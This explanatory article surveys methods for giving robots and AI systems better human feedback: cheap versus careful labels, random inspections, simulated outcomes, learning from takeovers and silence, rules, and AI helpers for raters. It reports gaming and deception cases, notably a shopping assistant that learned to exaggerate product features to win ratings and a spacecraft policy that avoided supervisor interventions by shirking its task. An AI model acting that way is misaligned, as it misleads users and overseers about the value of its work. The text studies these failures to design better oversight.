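Turning over every napkin would take too long, but a laboratory can turn over some and rate the rest from video. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to divide a budget between careful and cheap labels for yes-or-no questions about text. A careful label was the correct answer and cost $1 in an invented currency, while a cheap one came from a small language model and cost $0.10. They trained a larger model on the cheap labels first, then on the careful ones.

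| Budget | Best share of cheap labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | All | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | None | 87% |

The number of labels matters most when the budget is small, and cheap labels are a waste when it is large. With a budget in between, most of the early learning comes from cheap labels, and once they stop adding much, the remaining money is better spent on careful ones.

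This evidence applies only indirectly to robots, because no person rated anything and the larger model had probably learned much of what it needed from its original training on text. A reward model may have learned nothing comparable about torn napkins.

Mallen and Belrose also tried using the careful labels for the cases where the model's predictions were least confident. At $257, this raised accuracy from 77 to 79 per cent, which is within the margin of error. On a robot, this strategy could miss the episodes that need inspection, so some inspections have to be random. For example, a reward model trained on video ratings would give a confident score to a napkin with a hidden tear.

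Random inspections can also correct a measured success rate. Suppose raters approve 90 per cent of 1,000 folds from video, and someone then inspects 100 of the 1,000 at random. The inspector rejects 12 folds that the raters approved and approves 1 that they rejected. The corrected estimate is

90% − 12% + 1% = 79%

The standard error, the usual measure of sampling uncertainty, is about 3.5 percentage points. It would be 4.1 if the laboratory used only the 100 inspections. The 1,000 video ratings add little because inspection overturns so many of them. They would add much more if inspection overturned only 2 in 100.

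Thorough checking is easiest for a test set, which can be small. *FailBench* (2026), which tests how well vision-language models judge robot success, took some of its clips from Robometer's test data. It first reviewed the eligible clips by hand, because the source did not document whether people had verified the labels.

Inspection helps with the rater's mistakes, and selecting episodes at random keeps the inspected ones representative. However, inspection cannot reveal a harm so rare that it occurs in none of the 1,000 folds.

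### Rating after the consequences

Even a thorough inspection can miss damage that appears later, such as a chopping board warping after it has been through the dishwasher. Raters could wait before giving their rating, but the robot would learn nothing from the task in the meantime.

*RLHS* proposes simulating the consequences and showing them to the evaluator before asking for a rating. The experiments used chat assistants that advised shoppers. Only the assistant could see each product's features, so the shopper had to rely on its advice. With ordinary feedback, given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell. The assistant had learned to exaggerate, for instance by claiming that a television had a resolution it lacked.

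In the alternative setup, a language model simulated the purchase and revealed whether the product met the shopper's requirement before the evaluator gave feedback. The same model played the evaluator during training, but 200 people took part in the final test, half with each assistant.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
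| Rating once the outcome was known (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Rate of regretted decisions | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants equally until they found out what they had bought, so a laboratory that collected only immediate ratings would have seen no difference between the assistants.

The argument for simulation is that it can help even when it is inaccurate. An evaluator who has to imagine the outcome can be swayed by what the assistant said. A simulator that never sees the conversation may be wrong about the product, but the assistant cannot bias the result in its own favour.

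This independence is harder to achieve with a robot. In the shopping task, the simulator had access to the products' true features. A robot's simulator would probably have to start from camera images, which depend on the robot's actions. If a robot hand hovers in front of an object, a simulator that starts from the image may predict a successful lift, just as the rater would. The simulation would need to start from something the robot cannot control, such as a separate measurement of the object's position. It would also need to show the bad outcome, which current video models often fail to do.

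### Stepping in and holding back

A person supervising a robot can take over when it goes wrong. This produces a correction and also gives some information about the robot's behaviour before the takeover and whenever the person left it alone.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, worked out how to learn from both. Their supervisor watches a small self-driving car, takes over when its driving is no longer good enough, steers it back to safety and returns control. The method sorts the recording into three parts:

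- Driving well before a takeover counts as good enough.
- The last stretch before a takeover counts as bad.
- The supervisor's own steering counts as an example to copy.

The learner gives each action in each situation a cost, Q, and a threshold B separates acceptable actions from unacceptable ones. Training penalises the learner for costs on the wrong side of the threshold:

- good enough: penalty = max(0, Q − B)
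- bad: penalty = max(0, B − Q)

A third penalty applies whenever the supervisor's action has a higher cost than some alternative. Suppose B = 0. If the learner assigns a cost of −0.4 to drifting towards a wall and the supervisor takes over, the penalty is 0.4 and the next adjustment raises that cost. If the learner assigns a cost of 0.4 to a wide turn and the supervisor lets it pass, the penalty is also 0.4, but the adjustment lowers the cost.

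The researchers tested this on a real one-tenth-scale car that had to learn a sharp right turn. They counted the last 15 steps before each takeover, about 3 metres of driving, as bad.

| Learned from | Steps of human control needed to stop colliding | Jerkiness of final driving |
|---|---|---|
| Full demonstrations | Still colliding after 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| Takeovers only | 223 | 0.0217 |
| Takeovers and silence | 311 | 0.0135 |
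| (Human driver) | | 0.0114 |

Counting the times when the human didn't take over as approval required more human effort in this test but gave much smoother driving. A car that copies only takeovers learns to drive like someone avoiding a crash. The implied approval taught the car what ordinary driving looks like. The test was small, with one car and one corner.

Interventions mainly help fill gaps in the sample, because the supervisor responds to situations that the current policy gets into. Their timing also helps identify which movements were at fault more precisely than a single rating at the end does.

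### When silence counts as approval

Silence is evidence of good behaviour only if the person was watching, could see any problem and had time to act. Bıyık therefore treats silence as approval only when the person is present and able to intervene (*Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, 2025).

The strength of the evidence is easy to calculate. Let p be the share of the robot's actions that are bad, and let d be the chance that the person steps in when one occurs. If the person never interrupts a good action, the chance that an uninterrupted action is bad is

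p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose one action in ten is bad.

| Supervisor | d | Chance that an uninterrupted action is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Watching closely | 90% | 1.1% |
| Mostly looking at a phone | 20% | 8.2% |
| Unable to see the fault | 0% | 10% |

In the last row, silence provides no information. A learner that treats it as approval will mark every hidden fault as good behaviour. A long shift also produces far more silent moments than any rater could label by hand.

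People also stay silent when stepping in is not worth the trouble. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, build this into their model of the supervisor. They assume that a person compares the action they would take with what they expect the robot to do:

P(steps in) = Φ(value of own action − expected value of robot's action − c)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and c is the effort of taking over. Suppose a robot's arm is moving quickly towards a jar on the edge of a worktop. A person who took over would slow the arm down, which is worth 0, and c is 1. If the jar is glass and the person expects the robot's action to be worth −3, the chance of stepping in is Φ(2), or 98 per cent. If the jar is plastic and the expected value is −0.5, the chance is Φ(−0.5), or 31 per cent. So not stepping in is strong evidence that the person thought the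 glass jar was safe, but it reveals much less about what they thought of the plastic one.

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the method on a real robot arm that had to push an eight-sided block through a matching hole. The starting policy could not do it. After four rounds of three supervised attempts each, the robot succeeded 80 per cent of the time, while methods without a model of the supervisor barely improved. In a separate study with ten people, the supervisor model predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural network.

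The model assumes that people correctly predict what the robot will do, and participants watched three of its attempts beforehand to make this more likely. Someone who overestimates the robot will stay silent for too long, and the learner will count the silence as approval. The model also considers only the current moment, so it can't represent a person who waits to see whether the robot will recover.

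### Late and clumsy takeovers

People sometimes intervene late because they are distracted or because they choose to wait. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) had people supervise a car in a simple driving simulator. Some did not react in time, while others saw a mistake developing and gave the car a chance to correct it.

Late takeovers are a serious problem for Spencer and colleagues' method, because much of the bad driving then falls outside the stretch that counts as bad, and the learner treats it as approved. On a simulated motorway, every test run of a policy trained this way ended in a collision or off the road. A policy trained only to copy the human's driving during takeovers did slightly better, failing in 85 per cent of runs.

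Zhu and colleagues reduced this to 34 per cent by asking supervisors how late they had been in taking over. The scale had four levels, from a minor slip to a crash that had already happened or that nobody could prevent. The learner then compares stretches of driving. A stretch that led to a takeover must be worse than a stretch that didn't, provided that the supervisor was at least as tolerant during the first. The learner converts these comparisons into a cost for each action using the usual choice formula, with costs in place of returns.

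The advantage was much smaller on a roundabout (24 per cent of runs failed, against 30 per cent with Spencer and colleagues' method) and at a junction (40 against 44). The motorway test also provided over 2,200 takeovers to learn from, and the researchers had set the supervisors targets for how late to intervene. When the learner used those targets instead of the supervisors' own reports of how late they intervened, the motorway failure rate rose from 34 to 58 per cent. So the method needs supervisors to report this honestly and fairly accurately, even though the question is awkward.

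People also wait for different reasons, so ten seconds of silence could reflect patience or confusion, depending on the person. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people supervised a robot exploring an area. Novices relied on clear signs, such as the robot stopping, and one admitted that they could have stepped in sooner. Experienced operators deliberately gave the robot time and took over when its route became inefficient.

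The corrections are often poor. *Q-OIL* (2026) had eight people with remote-control experience supervise simulated robots. They sensibly tended to step in when the robot stalled, but their action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections. *Q-OIL* therefore uses corrections as hints. RECAP marks every human correction as positive, and if its operators were no better than these eight, at least three in ten of those marks would be wrong. Its operators may well be more skilled, though, and a correction can succeed despite one clumsy movement.

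### Avoiding the supervisor

A robot can also avoid interventions without doing its job. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated spacecraft whose supervisor stops it whenever it descends too fast near the ground. When the spacecraft's only objective was to avoid being stopped, it learned to stay away from the ground. A kitchen robot with the same objective could learn never to pick up a glass.

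How well an agent can learn a task by avoiding interventions depends on when people intervene. If the supervisor stops every action except the best one, the agent can avoid interventions only by doing the task perfectly. But if the supervisor stops only one especially dangerous action, many useless policies will also avoid interventions. Most real supervision is closer to the second case, because people won't spend their time correcting every small inefficiency.

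The remedy is to start from a policy that already has some skill and penalise it for changing more than it needs to. Training then maximises

−(interventions) − ω × (distance from the starting policy)

where distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and ω sets its weight. The spacecraft trained this way did land. Pronovost and colleagues prove that, with enough training, the new policy needs no more interventions than the old one. But the starting policy has to supply the knowledge of the task, and it will also keep any bad habits that nobody stops.

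Fewer takeovers are weak evidence that a robot has improved, because the robot may be doing less or the supervisor may have begun to trust it. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends recording separately when people take control to prevent harm, correct an action, audit a result or approve a change. Otherwise a single intervention could count as a safety action, as training data and as evidence about the robot's independence. Total human work can also grow while takeovers become rarer, because people are spending more time on labels and audits.

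### Saying how much and why

Raters can do more than choose between two videos, even if they never touch the controls. Bıyık describes one interface where they also mark how strongly they prefer an attempt, and another where they ask for more or less of some quality, such as speed. They can also comment in ordinary language, such as by asking for larger slices of cake. Learning from these comments took about half as long as learning from comparisons, because the rater had to watch only one attempt at a time.

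These methods mainly help the reward model generalise. The more a rater explains, the fewer reward functions fit the ratings. Rating the strength of a preference can also record how much worse an injury is than a few lost seconds, which a plain choice cannot. But this works only if somebody has seen the injury and the scale extends far enough to reflect its severity. If a rater has already used "much better" for a neater fold, using it again for avoiding a knife wound will teach the robot to value the two equally.

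### Rules alongside the rater

Some requirements are easier to measure than to see. Suppose a robot has to put a wine glass in a rack without gripping it too hard. An engineer could write the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for conditions that unfold over time:

always (grip force ≤ 15 newtons) and eventually always (distance from slot ≤ 1 cm)

"Eventually always" means that from some moment on, the glass stays in its slot until the recording ends. A glass that touches the slot and then falls out does not pass.

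Software can also calculate by how much an attempt passes or fails. For each condition, it takes the worst relevant reading, subtracts it from the limit and divides by the limit. If the force peaked at 22 newtons and the glass came to rest 0.4 cm from its slot, the margins are

- force: (15 − 22) / 15 = −0.47
- distance: (1 − 0.4) / 1 = 0.6

The lower margin decides, so the attempt fails by 0.47. A rater watching the video would probably have approved it.

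| What happened | Rater watching video | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| The grip reached 22 newtons and started a hairline crack | Pass | Fail |
| The glass looked settled but sat 2 cm from its slot | Probably pass | Fail |
| The robot racked the glass with wine still in it | Fail | Pass |
| The robot's elbow knocked a cup off the worktop | Fail | Pass |

The last two rows show the usual weakness of rules, that somebody has to think of them. In the example from Tian and colleagues, where the lid hit a bowl, the robot would pass any check of the lid's final position, but a person would mark it down.

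Rules also depend on what the robot can measure. Bedi's simulated robot judged its success from its joints alone, and 238 of the 500 cube transfers it approved had failed. Checking the cube's true position caught all 238, but only a simulator provides that position directly. A real laboratory would have to estimate it from cameras or put a sensor in the rack.

A rule's large advantage over a rater is that it can check every episode. Nobody will watch every recording from a large fleet of robots, but software can scan them all for excessive force. For the faults it covers, a rule reduces both rater mistakes and gaps in the sample, and it removes the need for a reward model to predict the verdict.

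When a rule conflicts with a rater's score, how the reward combines them can determine which attempt ranks higher. Suppose a robot racks one glass neatly but cracks it and exceeds a 15-newton force limit, then racks another untidily but intact. The rater scores the first 90 and the second 60. Subtracting 20 points for breaking the limit leaves the cracked glass ahead, at 70, while treating the limit as a veto puts the intact one first. A veto still doesn't reward the robot for staying well below the limit, so training may push it to 14.9 newtons, and the engineer needs to be right that 15 is safe.

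### Help from other models

The last option is to give the rater an assistant. In 2018 Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modelling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. The idea is to train helpers on questions that people can judge easily, then use the helpers to judge harder ones. For a kitchen robot it might work like this:

1. People rate answers to a narrow question, such as whether anything moved that should have stayed put.
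2. A reward model fitted to those ratings trains a helper to answer that question.
3. A person rates a whole cleaning session with several helpers' answers to hand.
4. Those ratings train the robot, and the process can repeat with harder tasks.

This is meant to reduce the rater's errors on work too long or complicated to check unaided. It assumes that answering each narrow question is easier than judging the whole task. It also passes mistakes from one step to the next. If people in the first step overlook small movements, the helper will probably overlook them too, and the final rater will believe nothing moved.

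A simpler kind of help is a written critique that lists possible faults. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues found in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) that critiques written by a language model helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed in summaries. In debate, a related method, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Mallen and Belrose cite experiments in which judges who lacked some of the relevant information made better decisions when the debaters were more persuasive.

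These results come from text, so they are indirect evidence for robots. A critic of summaries can quote the sentence that is wrong, but a critic of robot video first has to work out what happened, and current models are weak at this. At the rates Liang and colleagues measured for GPT-6.1 Sol on whole videos, it would flag about 32 moments in recordings with 100 setbacks, 24 of them correctly. A rater who looked only at those moments would save a lot of time but miss 76 setbacks. The flags would be useful to a rater who watched the full recordings.

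### Shared blind spots

The main objection to AI help is that the helper may miss the same things as the person. Suppose the rater misses 20 per cent of faults and the helper misses 30 per cent. If a fault gets through only when both miss it, then

share that gets through = rater's miss rate × share of those misses that the helper also misses

Suppose a rater misses 20 per cent of faults and a helper misses 30 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 per cent, of faults escape both. If the helper misses everything the rater misses, 20 per cent still escape, and the helper has contributed nothing despite finding 70 per cent of all faults. A helper's value therefore depends much more on how often it finds the faults that this particular rater overlooks than on its overall accuracy.

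A helper will probably miss some of the same faults as the human rater. It usually works from the same video, so neither can see a tear on the underside of a napkin. It may also have learned from people's approvals, including approvals of torn napkins. Adding a second helper may not solve this. The three evaluators that Tian and colleagues tested worked in different ways, yet all three kept raising their scores while a lid knocked into a bowl.

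A model trained on unreliable labels need not reproduce all of their errors. Mallen and Belrose point to earlier work in which a strong language model became more accurate than the labels it was trained on. This can happen when the model is already competent in the subject and the errors follow no pattern it can easily copy. Careless ratings of a robot might contain errors of this kind, but when every rater misses the same fault from the same camera, the error is consistent and the model can learn it.

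A helper that reads the gripper's force sensor is likely to add more than a more capable one that uses the same video as the raters. Laboratories could measure how much a helper adds by mixing 50 napkins with known tears into a batch of 500, having people rate the batch with and without the helper, and comparing how many tears they find. They could also count how many intact napkins people reject, because a fluent critique of a fault that isn't there could persuade people to reject good work.
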